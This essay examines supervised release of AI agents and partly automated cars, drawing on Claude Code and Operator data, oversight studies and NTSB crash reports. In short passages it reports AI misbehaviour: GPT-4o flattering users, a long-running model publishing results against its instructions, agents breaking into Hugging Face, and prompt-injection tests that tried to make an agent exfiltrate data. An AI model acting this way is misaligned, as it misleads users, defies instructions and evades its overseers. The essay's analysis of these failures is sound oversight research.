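# Supervised Public Deployment of AI Agents: Real Oversight or False Reassurance?

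## What does it mean to release an AI agent under human supervision?

Supervised public deployment means releasing a partly autonomous system to ordinary users on the condition that a person monitors it and is responsible for what it does. Carmakers sell driving systems on these terms, and AI companies have released software agents on similar terms.

When a Tesla driver taps "Start Self-Driving" on the touchscreen, a blue line on the screen marks the path ahead, and the car begins to steer, change lanes and make turns toward the destination. According to the product's web page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver must supervise actively and remains responsible for the car's speed and control at all times. The page also warns, "Do not become complacent." The driver can take over by pressing the brake or turning the wheel.

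Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, may pause partway through a programming job to ask the developer for approval. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a box on the screen shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and the line "This command requires approval". The developer can give four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about this kind of command; yes, and switch to a mode in which software reviews the commands instead; and no. Three of the four let the command run, and two of those also reduce later requests for approval.

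There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, uses a practical one, an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. How much an agent does alone is partly a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper sorts agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Self-driving cars have a longer record of release under much the same condition of human supervision, though few people would call them AI agents.

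### Who has to watch

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The line that matters here runs between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must "constantly supervise" it, in the words of the SAE chart that the education campaign PAVE (2026) distributes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, boils this down to "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 4 nobody needs to watch: within a limited service area the system does all the driving and the people inside are passengers, as NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* explains. (Level 3 sits between them. The system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it requests this.)

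A driving automation level describes how the work is divided between the car and the driver, not how well the car drives. The web guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. A car can therefore finish a hundred trips without help and remain at Level 2, because its maker released it expecting a driver to catch any failure on the next trip.

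### Four ways to supervise

One way to supervise an agent is to approve each step before it happens. Claude Code originally required the user's approval by default for every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This lets the user stop a harmful step before it happens. But the work grows with the number of steps, and the user sees one command at a time, which may reveal little about where a long series of them is heading.

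Watching and interrupting is a different job from approving each action, because the system keeps running and safety depends on somebody noticing trouble. The driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise this way, since nobody could approve every movement of a steering wheel. Users of coding agents seem to drift toward it as they gain experience. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the combination as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, though the company also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. Counting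 interruptions also misses any failure that nobody noticed.

A user can also leave the agent to work alone and review the result afterwards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and its engineers review the proposed code changes in the morning. This suits work that stays in draft until someone accepts it, but not actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email or driving a car.

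Finally, the person may only answer when the system asks for help, which is roughly the Level 3 arrangement. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The weakness of this arrangement is that the system will not ask about a failure it does not detect. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

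Products combine these methods. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes three of them in Operator, a web-browsing agent the company released that year. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for approval before it submitted an order or sent an email. A "watch mode" required close supervision on email and financial sites. The agent also handed control back to the user when it got stuck or reached a login page. Describing a product as having "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying which methods it uses and for which actions.

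### Two claims that can come apart

Supervised deployment rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The oversight claim is that the supervising person catches enough failures in time to keep harm low. The evidence claim is that supervised use produces reliable information about safety, and that this information reaches the people who must act on it.

Claude Code supplies a case in which the evidence claim held up much better than the oversight claim. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them for approval, so they were evidently willing to refuse some things, and a controlled experiment with paid testers also pointed to weak checking. Anthropic concluded that many people were clicking by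 reflex, and it changed the product. The supervision was poor, and the records of use helped to show as much to people who could do something about it. (Those people worked for the seller. Outsiders have the figures because the company chose to publish them.)

For the opposite case, suppose a car drifts toward the barrier on a certain kind of bend, and for years its drivers always brake in time. Nobody gets hurt, so the oversight claim holds. But if the maker keeps no record of why the drivers braked, and the regulator collects only crash reports, nobody who could fix the fault learns of it. The maker might even relax the supervision because there have been no crashes, although it was the drivers who prevented them.

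Both claims can also fail together. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free Level 2 mode struck a stationary car at more than 70 mph, and the records showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact. Three people died, all in other vehicles. The investigators found overreliance on the automation in both cases, along with alcohol and speeding in one. They also found that Ford lacked a mechanism for learning about such crashes, which limited what it could report to the regulator.

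False reassurance is confidence in a system's safety that exceeds what the supervision and the evidence justify. It can occur even when the system is safe, because a maker or a regulator can be right about a product by luck, without good grounds for the belief. Users can be falsely reassured too, and marketing may contribute. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Germany's Transport Ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading in October 2026, because the driver has to pay attention throughout, and that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla's American page keeps the old name and places a claim of seven times fewer collisions directly above the warning against complacency. A driver who believes the claim has less reason to heed the warning.

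### The job that automation leaves over

Researchers who study human attention have named two of the ways supervisors fail. In vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. In automation complacency, people check a machine too little because it has usually been right.

Both ideas appear in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers were replacing manual control with computers. In Bainbridge's account, the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not automate, plus the duty of monitoring the rest and taking over when something goes wrong.

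People do this monitoring badly. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also stop watching a system closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm would still need someone to notice when it stops working.

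The deeper difficulty, Bainbridge argued, is that the plant's owners install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. When the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, checking its decisions as they happen is what she called "an impossible task". Taking over when something unusual goes wrong is also hard, because skills fade without practice and an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks a feel for its current state. Manual operators, she observed, sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get that feel.

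Bainbridge was reasoning from other people's experiments and from industrial cases, and a gradual decline in attention doesn't justify her word "impossible." Her operators were also trained employees, whereas car owners have usually had no training for this role and so are unlikely to do better. Her argument applies less well to a developer facing permission prompts. Because a prompt interrupts, the developer doesn't have to stay alert for a rare signal; the danger is that the hundredth prompt looks like the previous ninety-nine. That problem is better described as complacency, while a driver on an empty highway is exposed to both complacency and declining attention.

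### Where cars and software differ

The most obvious difference is time. One of the Fords that the NTSB investigated was traveling at 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet every second. Bainbridge thought an operator could shut a process down by hand if it could tolerate a delay of some minutes for diagnosis. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Driving failures can unfold within seconds, so by her standard it is not enough to rely on the driver to step in. A developer can study a permission prompt for as long as necessary before answering it. Once approved, though, a command that deletes files may finish before anyone watching could stop it.

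The kind of harm differs too. A crash injures people, often people who never agreed to take part, while much of what a coding agent does can be reversed. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible. That figure is reassuring, but Claude produced it by looking at each action in isolation, and it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where one can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects checking to take more effort in law, medicine or finance.

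Agents also do more varied work than cars. A driver supervises one car doing one thing, and any licensed driver knows what good driving looks like. An agent may run tests one minute and change access rights the next, and its user may be competent to judge only one of these. Several jobs can also run at once; OpenAI advertised that Operator could order a mug on one site while booking a campsite on another. Evidence from driving is therefore a good guide to how people behave around a machine that is usually right, but a poor guide to how much damage follows when they stop checking.

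### From beta testers to automated reviewers

Tesla began its public trial in October 2020, when it gave FSD Beta, a version of its Full Self-Driving software, to a few drivers in the United States. The program later grew to hundreds of thousands of drivers, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla drops ‘Beta’ tag for Full Self-Driving software, launches ‘FSD (Supervised)’*. In spring 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" and offered a free one-month trial, but drivers still had to supervise the software. Stumpf (2024) wrote in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised* that the software had left beta at least in name.

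OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, to US subscribers on its Pro plan. The company called it a research preview and said it wanted to learn from real use before widening access. In July 2025, it integrated Operator into ChatGPT. Coding agents spread quickly in the same period. According to Anthropic, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

User approval soon stopped being the normal arrangement. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and allows or blocks them in place of the user. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, has also built an automated reviewer. On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14. It said the reviewer had matched or beaten human approval in its tests.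 If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In October the company said that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the agent is making high-stakes changes to production systems that customers depend on.

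## Why do developers say that supervised release makes AI safer?

Under a policy it calls "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a system, studies how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. The fullest defense of the policy is OpenAI's early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, in which the company concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

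That conclusion assumes that AI progresses gradually. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all mental work, to arrive in a single jump. If it did, developers would learn little from weaker systems about the one that mattered, and they could practice for it only by treating each system more cautiously than its apparent power warranted. OpenAI says it did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, which would let developers learn about each system from the one before it.

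Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk (2016), made a bolder claim in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, writing that partial autonomy in cars was already much safer than a person driving alone, "when used correctly", and that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or legal liability. On this view, release benefits the public immediately, in addition to what developers learn from it.

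Developers make four claims for supervised release. Real use exposes agents to situations that no test includes. A human supervisor limits the harm while these situations come to light. Developers then use the supervisor's corrections to improve the system. And because release is gradual, users, firms and regulators have time to adapt.

### Situations that no test contains

In July 2016, a critic of Tesla objected that untested components belong in the lab, not on the street. Musk replied that Tesla had tested Autopilot extensively but that "there is no substitute for real world experience" (CleanTechnica, *What Does Tesla Autopilot “Beta” Mean?*, 2016). He made the point again in January 2026, when he said, "Reality has a super long tail of complexity" (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026).

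The long tail consists of situations that are individually rare but together common enough to matter. If a confusing road layout turns up once in ten million miles, a test fleet that drives one million miles will probably never encounter it. Tesla's customer fleet, which Musk said was already learning from three million miles a day in 2016, would encounter it about twice a week.

Pre-release tests of software agents fall short as much because of people as because of rare events. Anthropic argues that such tests cannot fully establish how an agent will behave, because the model, the user and the product together determine how much it does alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the newest version of the argument, based on a model built to work unattended for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that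 the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

This step assumes that somebody recognizes a failure and records it, and that the next system will be similar enough for the lesson to apply. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as saying that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. Trager was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

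The argument also doesn't establish how much experience is enough. In 2016 Musk expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion miles before approving true self-driving. By January 2026 his figure for safe unsupervised driving was roughly 10 billion. When Tesla's fleet later passed that mark too, Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* reported that an unsupervised version still did not appear close.

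### A person to limit the harm

Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, had other safeguards besides approval prompts and watch mode. OpenAI said that when users took over to enter a password or payment details, Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what they typed. OpenAI also trained it to decline some tasks outright, such as banking transactions, and a separate monitoring model could pause it if something looked suspicious.

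OpenAI carried much of this over to Operator's successor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers the product's tests and safeguards, describes a watch mode that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. At launch, OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory of earlier chats and restricted its network access. It presented these limits as provisional, with supervision starting tight and loosening as evidence comes in. Watch mode, for instance, might change based on "what we learn from deployment".

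The card also reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, about the same as two versions of Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI considers the 91.0% figure an underestimate. For the most serious actions, the rate was 100% for completing financial transactions and for changing permissions on documents, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes messages. These are good results, but they measure only how often the agent asks, and the oversight claim also depends on whether the user, once asked, spots a mistake.

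The agent's safety depended partly on the user. OpenAI tested the agent against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in places such as web pages. When these instructions told the agent to find private data and send it out through its visual browser, the model resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the newer version of Operator. OpenAI notes that it tested the model alone. Filters, monitors and the user's confirmation had to stop the attacks that the model did not resist.

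Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 study that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", rather than approving every action. It advised governments against requiring approval of each step, which it thought would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is a reasonable response to tasks with hundreds of steps. But being in a position to intervene is easier to achieve than intervening, because a supervisor who is able to stop the agent may not be paying attention when it makes a mistake.

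The second step depends on the person paying attention, recognizing the trouble and having time to act. So does Musk's claim that the system is safer "when used correctly," which covers drivers who supervise as instructed. Tesla, however, sells the system to anyone who can pay for it.

### Corrections as training data

When a driver takes over or a user rejects an agent's plan, the developer can get a record of the situation and a sign that the system handled it badly. Engineers can train the next version on the example or turn it into a test. Musk calls this "fleet learning". OpenAI told Operator's users that it would not train on their data if they switched off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", so it could train on data from those who left it on.

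OpenAI's account of its long-running model offers some evidence that the loop can work. After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own description of how its staff used the model, and the replay tested the safeguards only on kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

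This helps only if the developer interprets corrections correctly. A driver may brake because the car has made an error, because they are nervous, or because they want to stop at a shop. Approvals are even harder to interpret. If a user clicks "yes" without reading, the developer's record shows that the user accepted the action, and training on that record teaches the agent that the action was fine. Poor supervision therefore lets the failure through and also mislabels it. The developer may not even get a usable record. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link requests into sessions when other companies build agents on its models.

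### Time to adapt

Finally, OpenAI considers the steady improvement of AI models good for safety because the public has met a series of slightly better systems and could adjust to each one. OpenAI followed this pattern on a small scale with Operator. It gave the agent a limited first release and planned to widen access once it was confident in the agent's "safety and usability at scale".

This argument assumes that the steps are small and come slowly enough for institutions to respond. Less than six months passed between Operator's launch and its integration into ChatGPT. Users can get used to a new tool in that time, but few regulators could study one and write rules for it. OpenAI acknowledges that people disagree about whether such releases help. It called the launch of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test" because people who expected sudden progress saw it as a setback for safety, while those who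 expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

### A flattering chatbot

The clearest documented case of public use exposing a fault that testing had missed involves GPT-4o, a chat model rather than an agent. The fault was in what it told people in ChatGPT, and no supervisor was there to prevent any harm.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't prevent the release. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off". OpenAI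 weighed their unease against the favorable numbers and decided to launch the update.

Two days of monitoring after the release revealed the problem. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This supports the claim that release reveals what tests miss, but less strongly than it first appears. The testers had noticed a warning sign before launch, so with better judgment OpenAI might have caught the fault without releasing the update. A specific test might also have caught it, and OpenAI said it would add one. The case is also a reason not to assume that training on users' corrections will improve a model. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped cause the sycophancy, because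 people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The trial was also large, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Motive and the burden of proof

Companies earn money while they learn from customers, which gives them a reason to find the argument convincing. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 statement felt like "marketing" and gave the company an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without testing it properly. Developers can reply that a profit motive does not make the argument wrong. Tests do miss things, and OpenAI paused its long-running model when it misbehaved.

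Motive matters more when the evidence is mixed and somebody has to decide, as with GPT-4o. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, made a criticism of this kind that is harder to answer than Marcus's. He accepted most of the 2025 statement, but he read one part of it as dismissing concerns as alarmist and saying to "just keep shipping" unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He also rejected the company's account of GPT-2's release as a relic of a more fearful period. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which made it an early example of iterative deployment. If he is right, iterative deployment is compatible with considerable caution, and a developer cannot cite it as a reason to be less careful.

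### People who never agreed

Supervised release also affects people who, unlike the buyer of a partly automated car, never accepted its terms, such as a cyclist in the next lane or a stranger who receives an email that an agent sent by mistake. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and told Nolan that no other industry would be allowed to do it. His claim about other industries is overstated, since carmakers were doing something similar a decade ago.

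The developers' best answer is Musk's argument that if a supervised system is safer than an unassisted driver, delaying it also puts people at risk without their consent. This argument works only if the system is safer with drivers as they really behave, and Tesla's safety figures are disputed. Even then, a lower average risk does not show that each bystander is better off, since a cyclist gains nothing from safer highways if the system handles bicycles badly.

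### Taking a product back

Developers can reply to many worries by pointing out that software is easy to withdraw, and the GPT-4o rollback is a good example. That case was easy because OpenAI had the previous version ready and users lost only an update that was a few days old. A whole product that people have paid for and rely on is harder to remove. When critics called on Tesla to disable Autopilot in 2016, Musk answered that this would make no more sense than disabling autopilot in aircraft. A company that sincerely believes its product saves lives has both a moral and a financial reason to keep it on the road, so it may require very strong evidence before it agrees to withdraw it.

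Withdrawing an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI's long-running model once posted its results publicly, against its instructions. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several outsiders had already used the method in their own work. Nobody was hurt, but if an agent had published someone's medical records, the disclosure would have been just as hard to undo.

### Learning from fewer people

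Perhaps a developer could learn the same things from employees, paid testers or a few trusted users, as Google did. In 2013 its self-driving car project, now Waymo, filmed employees using a system that drove on the highway and expected them to take over when necessary. Business Insider reported that one of them fell asleep at about 55 mph. Within days the company abandoned driver-supervised features to work only on cars that need no human intervention, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later said of driver assistance that "the better you make it", the more likely people are to trust it too much.

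Tesla gathered data another way before it sold Autopilot. According to CleanTechnica, its customers had already driven millions of miles in cars that carried the hardware and collected data, while doing all the driving themselves. A developer can use this method to find unusual roads without asking anyone to rely on the software, but not to learn how people behave once they do.

Developers reply that small groups miss rare events and may not resemble the public. This is a fair point, and the small trial of GPT-4o did mislead OpenAI. But how much a small trial can reveal depends on the fault. A handful of employees was enough to show that people doze off while supervising, because many people do so under the same conditions, whereas a fault that appears once in ten million miles takes a large fleet to find. The case for wide release is therefore strongest for rare faults, but catching those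 requires a supervisor to be alert when long experience suggests that nothing will happen.

OpenAI's 2025 statement said that riskier systems might be released only to trusted users or in controlled settings, and the company has never claimed that every model should go straight to everyone. OpenAI had not released the long-running model, its main example in July 2026, to the public when the failures were discovered.

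### Risks that arrive before release

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, a forthcoming model, had hacking abilities in the company's most dangerous category. The company said it would expand testing and security before any release and slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards.

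Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a broader change. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It cited Astra and a recent incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable.

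The original argument for supervised release was that developers start to learn about a model's real dangers when they release it, with a person supervising it to limit those dangers. But a model that can break out of its test environment may do serious damage before it has any users to supervise it.

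## Do drivers keep watching a car that mostly drives itself?

Researchers have filmed the drivers of partly automated cars for weeks at a time, tracked their eyes and logged when they took back control. Most of this evidence shows that drivers pay less attention than carmakers require. It also shows them stepping in thousands of times. It is much harder to establish how often they miss a danger, because a miss usually ends without a crash and goes unrecorded.

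### Rare signals and steady machines

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes a test in which volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer made a small jump every second, and 12 times in each half hour it jumped twice as far. Volunteers pressed a key whenever they noticed a double jump. They missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate stayed slightly above a quarter after that. Most of the decline in detection came early, which fits the half-hour limit that Bainbridge later took from this line of research.

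A highway gives a driver more to look at than Mackworth's clock gave his volunteers. A stopped truck also stays in view as the car approaches, and missing it can kill the driver, whereas the clock's double jump was over in an instant and missing it had no consequences. Mackworth's figures therefore don't carry over to driving, although the tendency to miss more as time passes may.

The classic experiment on automation complacency is more like driving a car that mostly drives itself, because an automatic system handled most of the malfunctions. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simple desktop simulator in 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while the system watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people, the system handled a constant share of the malfunctions, either about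 56% or about 88%. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose system kept changing.

However, when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was steady. Complacency in this experiment looks like a decision about where to direct limited attention. Supervising is the only official task of a driver in a Level 2 car, which should help them notice failures, but because the car steers itself, they are also free to find something else to do.

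People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to this, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener's image stays on display until the screener moves on to the next one, so the effect doesn't depend on the signal being brief.

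One reason may be that people stop thinking about the task. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If the same is true of drivers, an eye-tracking camera won't detect some lapses in attention, because a daydreaming driver can look straight ahead.

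Some evidence suggests that people miss more road hazards when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. In an earlier study, half the clips contained a hazard, and viewers needed less than half a second to detect 80% of them. A quick glance can be enough for someone who expects a hazard, but the driver of a reliable car has little reason to expect one.

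### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has studied drivers on real roads with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers gave volunteers partially automated cars and recorded their driving for a month.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The researchers looked for signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or adjusting the controls on the console. After a month with Pilot Assist, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show such signs as they had been at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (IIHS originally said that signs of disengagement had more than doubled. It later found errors in how its staff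 had coded the video, and recalculated.)

A later study followed 29 people who drove the same model for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they ate, groomed themselves or handled electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it, whether they used the system a lot or hardly at all.

Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analyzed the drivers in three groups. In the two groups with older software, drivers were more likely to be distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. Drivers with the newest software, which had improved attention reminders, did not become more distracted, but throughout the month they were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers could not say whether the software explained the difference. They had also recruited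 this group differently, accepting only people who drove a lot on highways.

Drivers who are distracted 30% of the time may look away from the road less than that, since a person can eat a sandwich while watching the road. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they prefer quiet stretches, where they would be more relaxed anyway, the road accounts for some of the difference. The samples are also small. But people who have agreed to be filmed probably behave better than usual, so the studies may understate the problem.

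Drivers often think they can relax. The NTSB cites an IIHS survey in which owners of Level 2 cars from three makers said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than with it off, and thought doing them was safer with it on. Depending on the make, 12% to 52% felt comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

### Learning the timing of the warnings

In a separate IIHS and MIT study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles.

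At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver only with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no hands for a short time, the screen showed an icon with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could clear this reminder by moving the wheel slightly, or by touching the turn-signal stalk or a dial on the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the alerts became louder and more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and Autopilot was disabled for the rest of the trip.

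IIHS compared the first week with the fourth. Reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to a stronger warning fell by 64%. Video showed that drivers had become less attentive despite the lower escalation rate. During the reminders, and in the ten seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. Once a reminder stopped, they let go of the wheel again sooner than they had in the first week.

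The two results are compatible because escalations depend on how quickly the driver responds to a reminder. A driver can prevent one by watching the road with both hands on the wheel, or by nudging the wheel occasionally while reading a message. Over the month, drivers got better at nudging the wheel. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if a system trains people to think that paying attention means moving the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. The NTSB investigated an extreme case, a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot had been engaged for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

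The sensor also gave false alarms. About half of the 3,858 warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Some drivers therefore learned to dismiss the reminders while holding the wheel properly, and people can easily stop taking a warning seriously when it is often wrong.

The study covers few people, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked the driver out. Its findings on distraction cover only the seconds around the warnings, not the whole drive. But they show that serious warnings can become less frequent while supervision gets worse, so a maker that relied on the number of warnings as its evidence of safety would be falsely reassured.

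### A glance that reset the timer

A camera aimed at the driver's face is harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel. Ford fits one to cars with BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, and both IIHS and Consumer Reports have rated BlueCruise favorably against its competitors. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 that involved BlueCruise in hands-free mode, and in March 2026 it found weaknesses in how Ford had set up the monitoring.

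The camera system issued an alert when a driver looked away from the road for five straight seconds. Detecting a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the count. In principle, a driver could look away for more than 95% of a trip without hearing an alert.

Late in the evening on February 24, a 44-year-old man in San Antonio was following navigation directions to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in his lane, and another driver had just steered around it. The road was straight and lit, and the NTSB calculated that he had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed.

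In the last five seconds, the man alternated between looking at the center screen and the road. He spent four seconds in total on the screen and one on the road, never looking at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The monitoring system recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

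The system had alerted him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the car was less than 900 feet from the Honda, well within the distance at which he could have seen it. He presumably looked up, because the alert did not escalate, but he did not recognize the danger. An alert can briefly bring a driver's eyes back to the road without making the driver understand what is there.

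Drivers who look back at the road need time to understand what they see. The NTSB cites a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens in which a hazard sometimes appeared just as drivers looked up from a display inside the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

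The car was also likely to miss a stopped vehicle like the Honda. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that the system was not designed to avoid crashes, but it did not mention this specific limit. The NTSB judged that the car's emergency braking probably could not have handled the situation either. The driver may not have known that he was the only protection against hitting a stopped car.

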